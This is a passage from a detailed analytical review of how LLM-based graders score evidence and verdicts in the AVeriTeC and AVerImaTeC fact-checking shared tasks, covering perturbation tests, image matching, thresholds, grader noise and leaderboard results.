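Recall responds as it should on most of these tests. It falls sharply when evidence is missing and barely changes when a system repeats itself or writes "two" for "2". Inserting an unrelated sentence lowers precision but not recall, as the definitions imply, because the sentence adds an unsupported fact to the retrieved evidence without changing which reference facts that evidence covers.

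GPT-4o clearly failed when Akhtar and colleagues shuffled the words until the text was no longer understandable. It still gave the text nearly full credit, perhaps because it inferred the original meaning from the reference. The direct risk is small, since competing systems are unlikely to submit shuffled text. But word order often carries meaning, as in who sued whom, and a grader that is insensitive to it could accept evidence that reverses the facts.

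Replacing words with synonyms cut recall nearly twice as much as shuffling them. Some of that drop may be justified, because automatic replacement often picks a word that doesn't fit the context. Even so, if the grader were matching evidence by meaning, shuffling should have cut recall far more than synonym replacement.

The results for the verdict component are hard to interpret because the paper lists two sets. In the column labelled as Ev2R's own component, synonyms lower the score by 15.4% and repeated sentences lower it by 5.0%. In the column labelled DeBERTa, the model this component is supposed to use, they lower it by 85.7% and 68.0%. The paper's text identifies the DeBERTa column as the Ev2R component but also calls the component robust. If the DeBERTa figures are the right ones, the component that makes up half of the Ev2R score can fall sharply when only the wording changes.

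None of these tests changes a figure or reverses a statement, even though contradictory figures were one of the main problems with word overlap. The closest substitute is a test on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia pages. It contains pairs of nearly identical evidence in which a small factual difference makes one support a claim and the other refute it. Akhtar and colleagues took two sets of evidence about the same claim, treated one as the reference, and checked whether graders gave higher scores when both led to the same verdict.

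The correlation with the correct answer was 0.030 for METEOR and 0.229 for GPT-4o's recall score. Without a reference, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.014, as expected, because that method counts support and contradiction equally. DeBERTa had the highest correlation, 0.456, but its training data included other examples from VitaminC. A language model therefore detects small factual changes better than word overlap does, though 0.229 is still a weak correlation. That figure may somewhat understate GPT-4o's ability, because two sets of evidence can support the same verdict with different facts, and recall is low by design in such cases.

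### Correct evidence that differs from the reference

Low recall can mean that a system found nothing useful, or that it found good evidence the annotators did not record, as with the South African drinking figures and Nigeria's remittance ranking. Sometimes fact-checkers refute the same claim with different arguments. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim that Dr Fauci advised against wearing masks outdoors in a recent press statement. One fact-checker might show that someone else made the statement, and another that the statement itself is wrong, so their evidence could have no facts in common. Good evidence can also appear after the annotators have finished.

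Human ratings show roughly how common this is. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings for 198 pieces of evidence from that year's competition. Raters gave 82 of them a coverage score of 1 or 2, meaning they captured little or none of the reference, and gave 157 a relevance score of 4 or 5. These groups overlap by at least 41 pieces (21% of the total), which were relevant to the claim but covered little or none of the reference. Relevant evidence isn't always correct or sufficient, but this is a large group for a grader to misjudge.

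The share would probably be higher on the open web. The organisers gave every team a *knowledge store*, a collection of about 1,000 web addresses per claim. They built it partly by searching for the annotators' own questions and answers, and added the annotators' sources. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the reference evidence easier to find and other evidence harder.

Akhtar and colleagues present the verdict component as the answer to this objection. In the Nigerian case, neither the retrieved evidence nor the reference supports any fact in the other, so F1 is 0. If DeBERTa were completely certain that the evidence refutes the claim, Ev2R would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The component can therefore restore at most half of the lost credit. Invented evidence that points just as clearly to the right verdict would also get 0.5. Models of this type can also reach the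 right label through shortcuts, such as word overlap between the claim and the evidence.

The full score's correlation with human ratings of the verdict is 0.500, compared with 0.314 for GPT-4o's recall alone. The correlations for coverage (0.339 to 0.321) and relevance (0.277 to 0.297) change too little to matter. Almost all of the gain on the verdict comes from DeBERTa, which reaches 0.487 by itself. This is expected, because DeBERTa's task is nearly the same as the question the raters answered.

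These correlations cover all the evidence together, so they don't show how Ev2R treats evidence that is correct but differs from the reference. A direct test would be to take only the pieces with high relevance and low coverage, have people decide which are adequate, and check whether the full score separates the adequate pieces from the rest.

### Recall alone in the 2025 shared task

The 2025 organisers left out the verdict component. They also graded evidence by recall alone, because they did not want to penalise systems for useful background that the annotators had not thought necessary. To stop teams from winning by submitting large amounts of evidence, they counted only the first ten questions and answers for each claim. A correct verdict earned credit only if recall was above 0.5.

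Under this rule, the Nigerian evidence would score 0 instead of up to 0.5, and a correct verdict of "refuted" would not count. The competition checks each system's verdict only after the evidence has passed, so the verdict can't make up for low recall. Cao and colleagues' grader for AVerImaTeC also has no verdict component, and the same objection applies fully.

Without precision, the evidence score doesn't penalize a system for adding false or contradictory statements. A system could submit both that Nigeria ranks sixth and that it ranks seventh, and get credit for whichever figure the annotators recorded. The limit of ten doesn't prevent this, because one answer can contain many facts.

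More evidence raises recall within a single system. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. On the development set, its recall rose from 0.37 with three retrieved documents to 0.52 with ten. Wording also affected recall. With ten documents, recall was 0.487 when the system submitted summaries and 0.556 when a language model rewrote them as direct answers to the system's questions. Rewriting finds no new documents, but it may make the relevant facts clearer.

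The amount of evidence submitted mattered less for recall when comparing different systems. The team EFC submitted ten pieces of evidence per claim and had a recall of 0.35, while OldJoe submitted only four on average and had a recall of 0.39.

The organisers' report does not name the model that produced the official scores, but it was probably Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Yoon and colleagues ran Ev2R on their own computers with that model and the 0.5 threshold. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reports that the winning team, CTU AIC, also ran Ev2R locally with that model, but does not mention the threshold. Akhtar and colleagues had tested an earlier version, Llama 3.1 70B. Its recall did nearly as well as GPT-4o's on coverage but much worse on the verdict, at 0.128 compared with 0.314.

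In the competition, recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.404 (95% interval about 0.28 to 0.51) with human ratings of coverage and 0.244 with ratings of relevance. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues contrast these results with the near-zero correlations of 2024. The claims, systems and raters had all changed, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that the new grader is better. The earlier test is stronger evidence because it applied both methods to the same 278 pieces of evidence and found a similar gap.

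As expected, recall follows coverage more closely than it follows relevance, since recall and coverage both measure how much of the reference a system found. The correlation of 0.244 is more worrying for anyone who wants to know whether the evidence helps check the claim.

For whole systems, the agreement was much closer. Ullrich and Drchal reprint the results under both the old and the new method. In both cases the score is the share of claims with a correct verdict and sufficient evidence. The last column gives the average coverage rating from people, based on about 28 pieces of evidence per team:

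| Team | Score with METEOR | Score with Ev2R recall | Human coverage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.41 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |

METEOR would have put the baseline first and CTU AIC fifth. People gave CTU AIC the highest coverage rating by a wide margin, as did the new method. Across the six teams with human ratings, the new scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.94 with the ratings, and the old scores about −0.09. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the three in the middle of the human ranking are tied. The human ratings therefore support the choice of winner but can't confirm the order of second, third and fourth place.

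The new method also seems to be stricter about numbers. In 2024, systems averaged 0.29 on both numerical claims and claims about events. In 2025, they averaged 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on claims about events. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues think the change of grader contributed to this, although the 2025 rules also forced teams to use smaller models. Some of this strictness is an improvement, because contradictory figures should not pass. But a grader that accepts only the same figure will also reject evidence like the Nigerian ranking, where the difference does not affect the verdict.

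The worked examples in the 2025 report do not help separate these two effects. The example about contradictory figures repeats the 2024 report almost word for word, so it probably shows a failure of METEOR rather than of Ev2R. Ullrich and Drchal suggest applying Ev2R to the 2024 systems, which would be more informative. Those systems' designs and METEOR scores are already public, so researchers could see which kinds of evidence score higher or lower under Ev2R.

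## Comparing the images in the evidence

Text alone cannot always show which photograph a statement is about. Suppose a claim has two photographs, one from 2016 and one from 2019, and a system swaps their dates. Its evidence and the reference both contain one statement dating an image to 2016 and one dating an image to 2019. The numbers in the image tokens don't reveal the error, because each system numbers its own images, so a grader has to compare the pictures.

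### Three designs

Cao and colleagues tested three designs for the AVerImaTeC grader. The *text-only* design compares only the statements, so it would give full credit for the swapped dates. The *interleaved* design puts statements and pictures in one prompt for the model to judge together. The *separate* design matches the statements first, then compares the pictures that belong to matching statements.

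The interleaved design is closest to how a person would read the evidence, but the model has to match each picture to its statement. A system may submit ten statements, and the reference adds about three more. Ullrich and Drchal avoided a similar problem in their own fact-checking system by leaving pictures from web pages out of the prompt, so as not to overwhelm the model with easily confused images.

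### The separate design step by step

Cao and colleagues chose the separate design, which works as follows:

1. **Rewriting.** The language model that writes the evidence statements sees only text, with image tokens in place of the pictures. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is whether Trump pretended to be a palace guard at a meeting, and the answer is a picture. The resulting statement is "Trump dressed as [IMG_1] in the meeting."
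2. **Matching the text.** The grader compares the statements from both sides much as in Ev2R, but the prompt also tells it to treat all image tokens as the same piece of text and to list which statements match.
3. **Comparing the pictures.** For each match that involves pictures, a multimodal model rates how similar they look. In the shared task, Cao and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 and cancelled any match that scored below 8.
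4. **Counting.** Evidence recall is the share of reference statements that still have a valid match.

The calculation in the last step is:

evidence recall = (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ) / n

Here n is the number of reference statements. For each one, t is 1 if the text has a match and 0 if not, and v is 0 if the picture comparison cancels that match and 1 otherwise. The picture comparison can therefore lower the score but never raise it. If a system finds the right photograph but describes it in a way that fails the text step, the system gets no credit for the photograph.

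The grader has to treat all tokens as the same because their numbering is arbitrary, but this can cause mistakes when a claim has several pictures. Suppose two photographs both date from 2016, and a system correctly submits one statement about each. At the text step, the two submitted statements and the two reference statements look identical to the grader. If it pairs the statement about one photograph with the reference statement about the other, the picture comparison will cancel a match that should have counted.

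Under another rule in the prompt, a statement that no answer could be found contradicts any statement that gives one. In the test set, 3.2% of the reference answers are statements that no answer could be found. For these questions, a system can get credit for saying that it found no answer, but not for giving one.

### Scoring the Harris claim by hand

The claim that a photograph shows Kamala Harris with her parents has five reference statements. Suppose a system submits three statements, and the picture comparison gives the invented scores in this table:

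| Submitted statement | Submitted picture | Does the text match? | Picture score | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[IMG_1] was published in 2016." | The photograph from the claim | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| "Kamala Harris's mother died in 2019." | None | No, the reference gives 2009 | Not needed | No |
| "[IMG_2] shows Harris with Suneil and Rohini Parulekar at the 2016 Pratham gala." | A portrait of Harris alone | Yes | 2 | No |

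Only one of the five reference statements has a valid match, so recall is 1/5 = 0.20. Under the text-only design, the statement about the gala would also match, which would raise recall to 2/5 = 0.40. The shared task's evidence threshold is 0.3, so a correct verdict would count under the text-only design but not under the separate design.

Rejecting the portrait is reasonable, because the statement is false of the picture the system attached. But a person would probably still find the text useful, because it names the two people who were standing next to Harris, and the claim could refer to only one photograph.

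### Agreement with human judgments

Cao and colleagues compared the three designs on the 100 claims that a second group had re-annotated. They treated the original evidence as a system's output and the new evidence as the reference. Three annotators had already counted how many of the question-answer pairs in each set the other set covered. The new evidence covered 74.7% of the original pairs, and the original evidence covered 67.2% of the new ones.

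Each design then calculated recall for the same evidence. The table shows how closely its scores followed the human counts. The intervals assume that all 100 claims were used:

| Design | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.263 | 0.286 | 0.09 to 0.46 |
| Interleaved | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.33 |
| Separate | 0.332 | 0.381 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

The separate design has the highest correlations, but its advantage over the text-only design is uncertain. Both designs graded the same claims, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. With 100 claims, the difference in r would be significant on that test only if the two designs' scores correlated with each other at about 0.87 or higher. Cao and colleagues do not report this correlation.

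The picture comparison also could have changed few results in this test, because both sets of evidence came from people, who nearly always used the claim's own pictures. When two statements about a picture matched, they usually had the same picture attached and should have passed the comparison. The exceptions would mostly come from claims with several pictures. It is therefore unclear why comparing pictures would improve agreement much, and some of the gain may be due to chance or to differences between the prompts.

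All three correlations are low. One reason may be that each claim has only about three questions, so a single disagreement can change its recall by a third. The human counts also contain errors, though Cao and colleagues do not report how reliable they were. Still, the separate design's ρ is close to the ρ between GPT-4o's recall and coverage on AVeriTeC's written evidence.

Human-written evidence is in one respect an easier test than the output of real systems, because it follows the same format as the reference. Cao and colleagues later measured agreement on evidence from the competing systems and found that it was lower.

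The grading model had also changed by then. The comparison of designs used Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the shared task used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, so that others could reproduce the scores. Results from one team suggest that this change could matter. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Take It All*, describe the system that came second. They graded three versions of it themselves with Gemini 2.0 Flash and also submitted three corresponding versions to the public leaderboard, where the official grader was apparently Gemma:

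| Model used in the system | Evidence score with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Leaderboard evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.298 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.292 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 0.267 | 0.279 |

The Gemini 3 Pro and standard Qwen versions were almost tied under one grader and far apart under the other. The change of grader may not explain the difference, because the systems may have produced different evidence in the two runs. Scoring the same saved evidence with both graders would show whether it does.

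### Changing the text and pictures on purpose

Cao and colleagues also ran perturbation tests on 20 claims. They repeated the text changes from the Ev2R tests and added two for pictures. One replaced the pictures in the retrieved evidence with unrelated ones. The other resized or rotated them. The table shows the change in each design's evidence score:

| Change to the evidence | Should the score fall? | Text-only | Interleaved | Separate |
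|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the evidence | Yes | −29.2% | −19.8% | −28.5% |
| Shuffle the words | Yes | −10.2% | +4.1% | −17.9% |
| Replace pictures with unrelated ones | Yes | 0% | +9.4% | −32.7% |
| Change contractions | No | −1.6% | −7.4% | +1.5% |
| Write numerals as words | No | +1.8% | +21.3% | −11.3% |
| Write number words as numerals | No | −0.3% | +24.5% | +0.6% |
| Replace words with synonyms | No | −11.8% | +88.8% | −0.6% |
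| Add redundant words | No | −3.1% | +85.4% | −4.2% |
| Make the text less fluent | No | −4.9% | +31.4% | −0.7% |
| Change the structure of the argument | No | −1.6% | +30.8% | +4.8% |
| Resize or rotate pictures | No | 0% | +20.0% | −1.4% |

The interleaved design did badly. Its score rose when Cao and colleagues made the pictures irrelevant, and nearly doubled when they replaced words with synonyms. They conclude that even advanced multimodal models can be unstable when text and images are mixed.

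The size of the increases may exaggerate the problem. Nine of the eleven changes raised the interleaved score, and all eleven percentages are relative to the same score for the unaltered evidence. If the model happened to find very few matches on that first run, almost any later run would look like a large improvement. Even so, a grader is not usable if a harmless change can nearly double its score.

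These results also cover only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one way of arranging the prompt. Better models were already available when the shared task took place, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which Upravitelev and colleagues used in their system. A newer model might handle interleaved evidence better.

The table only partly supports Cao and colleagues' claim that the separate design is the most robust. Across the eight changes that should not affect the scores, the text-only and separate scores both moved by an average of 3.1%, up or down. The separate design's clearest advantage is that it detected the unrelated pictures, which the text-only design cannot do because it does not use images.

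Most of the smaller differences are probably noise. Twenty claims have about 60 reference statements. If a system's recall is 0.3, about 18 of those statements have a match, so gaining or losing one match changes the score by nearly 6%. The text-only and separate designs also match text similarly, yet synonyms lowered one score by 11.8% and the other by 0.6%.

Repeated grading gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. In *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, Jung, Yoon and Park (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to grade the output of the winning system, from team HUMANE, five times on the 152 development claims. The average evidence score was 0.588, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If each claim's score varies independently, the standard deviation for 20 claims would be about 0.039. Two gradings of the same evidence could then easily differ by 10%.

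Gemini may have been more consistent than Gemma. The text-only score changed by exactly 0% when only the pictures changed, so either the model gave the same answers to the same input or Cao and colleagues did not run it again. Small changes in wording could still have changed a few of the matches.

The 32.7% drop for unrelated pictures is too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't show how accurate the picture comparison is. About 62% of the reference questions are about a picture. If the matched statements had the same mix, and each had a picture attached, a perfect grader would have cancelled 62% of them. The actual drop was about half that. The model may have accepted many unrelated pictures, or the matched evidence may have contained fewer pictures than average. The paper doesn't report how many matches involved a picture, which would distinguish between these explanations.

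### Similar pictures and identical pictures

Unrelated pictures are an easy test, but when the pictures have something in common, the test is harder and the right answer depends on the statement.

When a statement is about where a photograph came from, the two pictures should be copies of the same photograph. Another photograph from the Pratham gala might show the same people in the same clothes, but it could have appeared on a different date. It might still score high enough on similarity to pass, even though the system has traced the wrong picture.

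A crop creates the opposite problem. If a website cut the gala photograph down to Harris's face, the crop would still come from the right photograph, and someone who traced it could establish the date. But the crop would leave out most of the original picture, so its similarity score might be below 8. The test with resized and rotated pictures doesn't cover this case, because those changes keep everything in the picture.

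When the picture is itself the answer, a different photograph can also be correct. For "Trump dressed as [IMG_1] in the meeting", any clear picture of the same uniform would work. Two such pictures can look quite different because of the background, the lighting or the person wearing the uniform. The text step can't help much either, because the statement contains almost no information without its picture.

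The same similarity score is used for all these cases. Cao and colleagues define a higher score as greater visual similarity, which leaves unclear whether a crop should get a 7 or an 8. If the system in the Harris example had attached another photograph from the gala instead of the portrait, a score of 8 would give a recall of 0.40 and a score of 7 would give 0.20, so one point would decide whether a correct verdict counts. It would make more sense to ask whether two pictures are copies of the same photograph when the statement is about the photograph's origin, and whether they show the same thing when the picture is the answer.

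The third-placed system, from team AIC CTU, used Google Lens to find web pages with pictures similar to the one in the claim. When a statement relied on one of those pages, the system attached the page's thumbnail instead of the claim's own picture. A thumbnail can be a crop or a different photograph, so the grader might reject it even when the text is right.

Ullrich and Drchal suspected that the grader expected pictures in a different form. They compared three ways of submitting evidence for the development claims:

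| Format | Pictures attached? | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 0.27 |
| Question and answer joined together | Yes | 0.33 |
| A self-contained statement | Yes, with some faulty image tokens | 0.35 |

They were concerned that the answers without pictures scored so close to the other formats, because many of the dataset's questions need an image search. But the text also changed between formats. An answer such as "2016" means little without its question, so the extra words alone could explain the rise from 0.27 to 0.33. A cleaner test would submit the same text with no picture, with the thumbnail, and with the claim's own picture.

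Neither paper by Cao and colleagues reports a test that checks the model's scores for pairs of pictures against human labels for the same pairs. Such a test should include crops, copies with added captions, different photographs of the same event, and photographs of the same person at different events. It would show how often a cutoff of 8 gives the right answer for each kind of pair. The overall evidence score cannot show this because it mixes errors in comparing pictures with errors in matching text.

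### An error in the prompt's example

The text-matching prompt contains worked examples that show the grader what to do. The one that Cao and colleagues print in full appears to contain a mistake. It has four submitted statements and five reference statements, and these three matter here:

| Statement | Content | Has a picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted 3 | Prince Philip wore the Royal Guard uniform on 14 January 2003. | No |
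| Reference 1 | A picture was taken on 20 January 2003. | Yes |
| Reference 5 | Prince Philip wore the Royal Guard uniform shown in a picture in January 2003. | Yes |

The example answer matches submitted statement 3 with references 1 and 5. The match with reference 5 is reasonable, since 14 January is in January 2003, but the match with reference 1 is not. One statement is about what a man wore and the other is about when someone took a picture. Even if the picture showed Prince Philip in the uniform, a statement about 14 January would not support a date of 20 January.

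This looks like a slip rather than a deliberately lenient rule, because when the same example checks the submitted statements against the reference, it matches submitted statement 3 only with reference 5. The slip doubles recall at the text step from 0.20 (1/5) to 0.40 (2/5).

Language models tend to copy the pattern of the examples in a prompt, so the faulty match could make the grader too lenient about dates, which matter a great deal for claims like the one about Harris. The prompt's other examples may counteract this, but the perturbation tests can't show whether they do, because none of them changed a date. Researchers could measure the effect by changing the dates in matching statements and running the grader with and without the faulty match in its prompt.

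### Evidence without a picture

The Prince Philip example also shows that recall can depend on how the grader treats a missing picture. The submitted statement has no picture, but both of its matches do. Recall falls to 0 if the grader cancels a match whenever a picture is missing, but stays at 0.40 if it skips the image comparison in such cases.

The competition's guide for participants, *AVerImaTeC Shared Task* (2025), allows text-only evidence but does not explain how the grader handles it when the reference has a picture. The two papers by Cao and colleagues don't explain this either. The teams described the rule differently. Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues (2026) write in *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims* that both the text and the image tokens must agree with the reference. Upravitelev and colleagues mention only a comparison of texts.

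The score of the winning team, HUMANE, suggests that evidence can sometimes match a reference statement about a picture without including one. HUMANE submitted only text, and 62.2% of the reference questions in the test set are about a picture. If every statement about a picture could be matched only by evidence with a picture, HUMANE's recall could not have been much above 0.38, even with perfect evidence for everything else. Its recall was 0.536, so it must have received credit for at least a quarter of the statements about pictures.

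This estimate is rough because the official score is an average over claims, not over questions. Another possible explanation is that the language model left out some of the image tokens when it rewrote the reference questions and answers. For example, "Harris was with two supporters at the 2016 Pratham gala" makes sense without an image token. The grader would have received such statements as plain text, with no image to compare.

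If the grader does skip the comparison, developers have a reason to leave pictures out, because a poor thumbnail can lose a statement a match it would keep without a picture. Tsoneva and colleagues, whose system came fourth, also relied on text-only evidence, and argue that current evaluation methods mainly reward reasoning based on text. Their evidence score was only 0.27, so leaving out pictures is not enough to do well.

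If the grader cancels these matches instead, it penalises systems for omitting pictures that are often unnecessary. Every system already receives the claim's picture, so attaching it again usually adds no information, and the shared task's evidence raters often considered it unnecessary. A fairer rule would assume that text-only evidence about "the photograph" refers to the claim's picture when the claim has only one, and require a picture only when the claim has several or when the picture is itself the answer.

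## From matched evidence to a system's score

The competition ranks systems by the *AVerImaTeC score*, which combines evidence recall with the verdict:

AVerImaTeC score = claims with a correct verdict and recall above λ / all claims

Here λ is the *evidence threshold*, which Cao and colleagues set at 0.3. Each claim earns one point or none. A correct verdict earns no point if the claim's evidence score is below λ, and once the score is above λ, finding more of the reference evidence earns nothing extra.

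The organisers require recall above 0.3, while Jung and colleagues say it only has to reach 0.3. The difference hardly matters, because recall can equal exactly 0.3 only when the number of reference statements is a multiple of ten.

### How many matches a claim needs

Test claims have 3.11 reference questions on average, so recall can take only a few values. This table shows how many matches a claim needs at each of three thresholds:

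| Reference statements | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.3, one match is enough for a claim with three reference statements (1/3 = 0.33) but not for a claim with four (1/4 = 0.25). An annotator who splits one of three statements into two can therefore raise the number of matches a system needs from one to two.

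In the dataset paper, Cao and colleagues report the scores of twelve baseline systems at all three thresholds. The four below use a hybrid strategy, in which a model writes the first few questions together and the later ones in response to the evidence so far:

| Models in the baseline | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
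| Qwen and Qwen-VL | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen and LLaVA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Average of all twelve baselines | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Scores fall much more when the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.4 than when it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. This is likely because claims with three reference statements need a second match at 0.4, and such claims are probably common. Gemini also goes from ahead of Gemma at 0.3 to slightly behind it at 0.4, though gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 amount to only a few claims.

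### What grading errors do to the score

When a claim is one match away from the threshold, a single grading error can decide whether it counts. Suppose the grader misjudges 10% of reference statements at random, both by missing real matches and by accepting false ones. If a claim has three reference statements and one real match, it wrongly fails when the grader misses that match and accepts neither of the others. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%. The other cases work in the same way:

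| Reference statements | Real matches | Should the evidence pass? | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | No | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 1% |
| 4 | 0 | No | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | No | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 16% |

These errors don't cancel out. Suppose there are 100 claims with three reference statements each, and a system's evidence truly matches none of the statements on 40 claims, one on 30, two on 20 and three on 10. The evidence should pass on 60 claims, but on average it would pass on 68. A weaker system with no match on 70 claims, one on 20 and two on 10 should pass on 30, but on average would pass on 47. Random errors would therefore raise both systems' results and shrink the gap between them from 30 claims to 21.

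The assumed rate of false matches may be too high. Cao and colleagues ran one baseline without web search, so it answered "No answer could be found" to every question that needed a search. Its evidence score was 0.06, and some of those matches were genuine, so the rate of false matches in that test was below 10%. But evidence from a real search is usually on the right topic, which makes a false match more likely. If the false-match rate were 5%, the 27% in the table would fall to 14%.

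### The 2026 leaderboard

Six teams took part in the test phase, and all of them beat the organisers' baseline:

| System | Evidence recall | AVerImaTeC score | Claims that counted (of 352) | Evidence items per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.536 | 0.5455 | 192 | 10.0 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.463 | 0.5369 | 189 | 11.2 |
| AIC CTU | 0.325 | 0.3466 | 122 | 9.8 |
| XxP | 0.270 | 0.2557 | 90 | 7.5 |
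| REVEAL | 0.277 | 0.2358 | 83 | 7.6 |
| fv | 0.163 | 0.1591 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Baseline | 0.171 | 0.1136 | 40 | 5.0 |

HUMANE won by three claims. Jung and colleagues graded its development-set output repeatedly, and their results show that variation in the grader alone could produce a gap of that size. With λ at 0, where only the verdict matters, the output scored 0.908 every time. With λ at 0.3, it scored 0.634 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If claims vary independently, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.015 on the larger test set. For the difference between two systems, when the organisers grade each one once, it implies about 0.021, which is larger than HUMANE's lead of 0.009. The gap of 67 claims between second and third place is far too large for grader variation to explain.

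HUMANE's lead in recall was much larger than its lead in the final score. ADA-AGGR may have spread its matches over more claims, which helps under the threshold, or it may have chosen the correct verdict more often. The leaderboard doesn't show which explanation is right because it omits the share of claims whose evidence passed the threshold.

The threshold makes the score depend mostly on evidence. On the development set, HUMANE's system had the same verdict accuracy (0.908) with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL 32B, but its AVerImaTeC scores were 0.634 and 0.532, respectively. Tsoneva and colleagues, who built XxP, also conclude that evidence retrieval is the main factor in a system's result.

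Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026) argue in *REVEAL* that the threshold hides a system's practical ability to identify misinformation. Their system chose the right verdict for 73% of development claims but scored only 30.3%. The objection is sound when the system found good evidence that the annotators had not recorded. But verdict accuracy alone is poor evidence of ability on this dataset, because 92.8% of development claims are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would beat both REVEAL's 73% and HUMANE's 90.8%.

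Ullrich and Drchal also raise the problem of unbalanced labels, which the threshold doesn't fully solve. HUMANE earned about 158 of its 192 points on refuted claims. If it had submitted the same evidence and answered "refuted" for every claim, it would have kept those points and scored at least 0.45, well ahead of third place.

Rare verdicts have little effect on the ranking. HUMANE earned no points on the roughly 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence", while the baseline earned about four. One possible reason is that statements reporting that no answer could be found can match only each other, and the baseline probably submitted more of them because its search methods were weaker.

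### The change of grader

Switching the grader from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the open model Gemma 3 27B makes scores easier to reproduce. Google can change or withdraw a closed model, but anyone can keep running the same version of Gemma, which made HUMANE's repeated gradings possible. An open grader also lets teams adjust their systems to score well with it, although the test references remained hidden.

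Scores from the two graders are not comparable, because a grader that accepts looser paraphrases will produce higher recall for the same evidence. A baseline used in both years suggests the difference could be substantial. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash three training examples and had it write all its questions at once. Its *question score*, the share of reference questions that its own questions matched, was 0.42 in the dataset paper and 0.55 in the competition.

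The baseline generated its questions before it searched, so better retrieval can't explain that rise. Gemma may be the more lenient grader, although changes to the prompts or the choice of examples could also have contributed.

The same baseline's evidence recall rose from 0.15 to 0.17, while its AVerImaTeC score fell from 0.13 to 0.11. These figures are harder to interpret because the 2025 version searched the live web and the 2026 version searched a fixed collection of pages. They don't show that retrieval improved or that fact-checking got worse.

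### How teams adapted to the metric

As in 2025, evidence recall doesn't penalise false or irrelevant statements, and the organisers counted only the first ten items per claim. They also limited each item to 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A system can still submit up to 15,000 tokens per claim, or roughly 11,000 English words, to match about three reference statements.

HUMANE submitted the maximum of ten question-answer pairs per claim. Its system wrote 20 pairs in four rounds of five, and a final model then chose a verdict and the ten most relevant pairs. Because the final model received all 20 pairs, its verdict could depend on evidence that the system did not submit.

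One item can also cover several reference statements. HUMANE's published example concerns a photograph that supposedly shows a 101-year-old woman with her 17th child. A single answer identifies the woman as Rosa Camfield, gives her age, identifies the baby as her great-granddaughter Kaylee, not her child, and dates the scene to March 2015. This is a good answer for a reader as well as for the grader. XxP went further and submitted retrieved passages without first turning them into answers.

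Both HUMANE and AIC CTU showed their models examples from the training set. Ullrich and Drchal say they wanted the evidence to follow the annotators' format. Their AVerImaTeC score on the development claims was 0.31 with answers alone and no pictures, and 0.39 when they joined each question to its answer and attached pictures. Self-contained statements scored 0.38, and the 0.01 difference from 0.39 is well within grading noise.

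AIC CTU added thumbnails to make the grader's image comparison easier, but only after its model had written the evidence and chosen the verdict. A matching thumbnail from this system therefore shows that the search found a page with a similar picture, but not that the model examined the picture.

REVEAL was tailored to false claims, which dominate the dataset. It added words such as "hoax" and "false" to some searches and gave their results twice the weight of results from a search for the claim itself. It also favoured pages from fact-checking organisations. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva describe a claim that a Finnish rock had stood on top of another for 11,000 years. The system found a figure of 11,500 years and labelled the claim "refuted", although the correct verdict was "supported". On the test set, REVEAL earned no points on the 49 or so supported claims, but its overall score was still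 twice the baseline's.

Cao and colleagues tried to exclude fact-checking sites from the collection of pages because such sites can reveal the verdict, but some pages evidently remained. HUMANE's example uses articles from Snopes, Africa Check and other fact-checkers that had debunked the same photograph years before the 2024 claim. A journalist would rightly use those articles too, but a system that finds them is mostly repeating an existing fact-check, and this counts the same in the score as finding the original source.

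### Memory and retrieval

Teams must give a web address for each evidence statement, but the published grading procedure doesn't check whether the page supports the statement. A model could therefore recall a fact from its training data, attach a loosely related page and get full credit.

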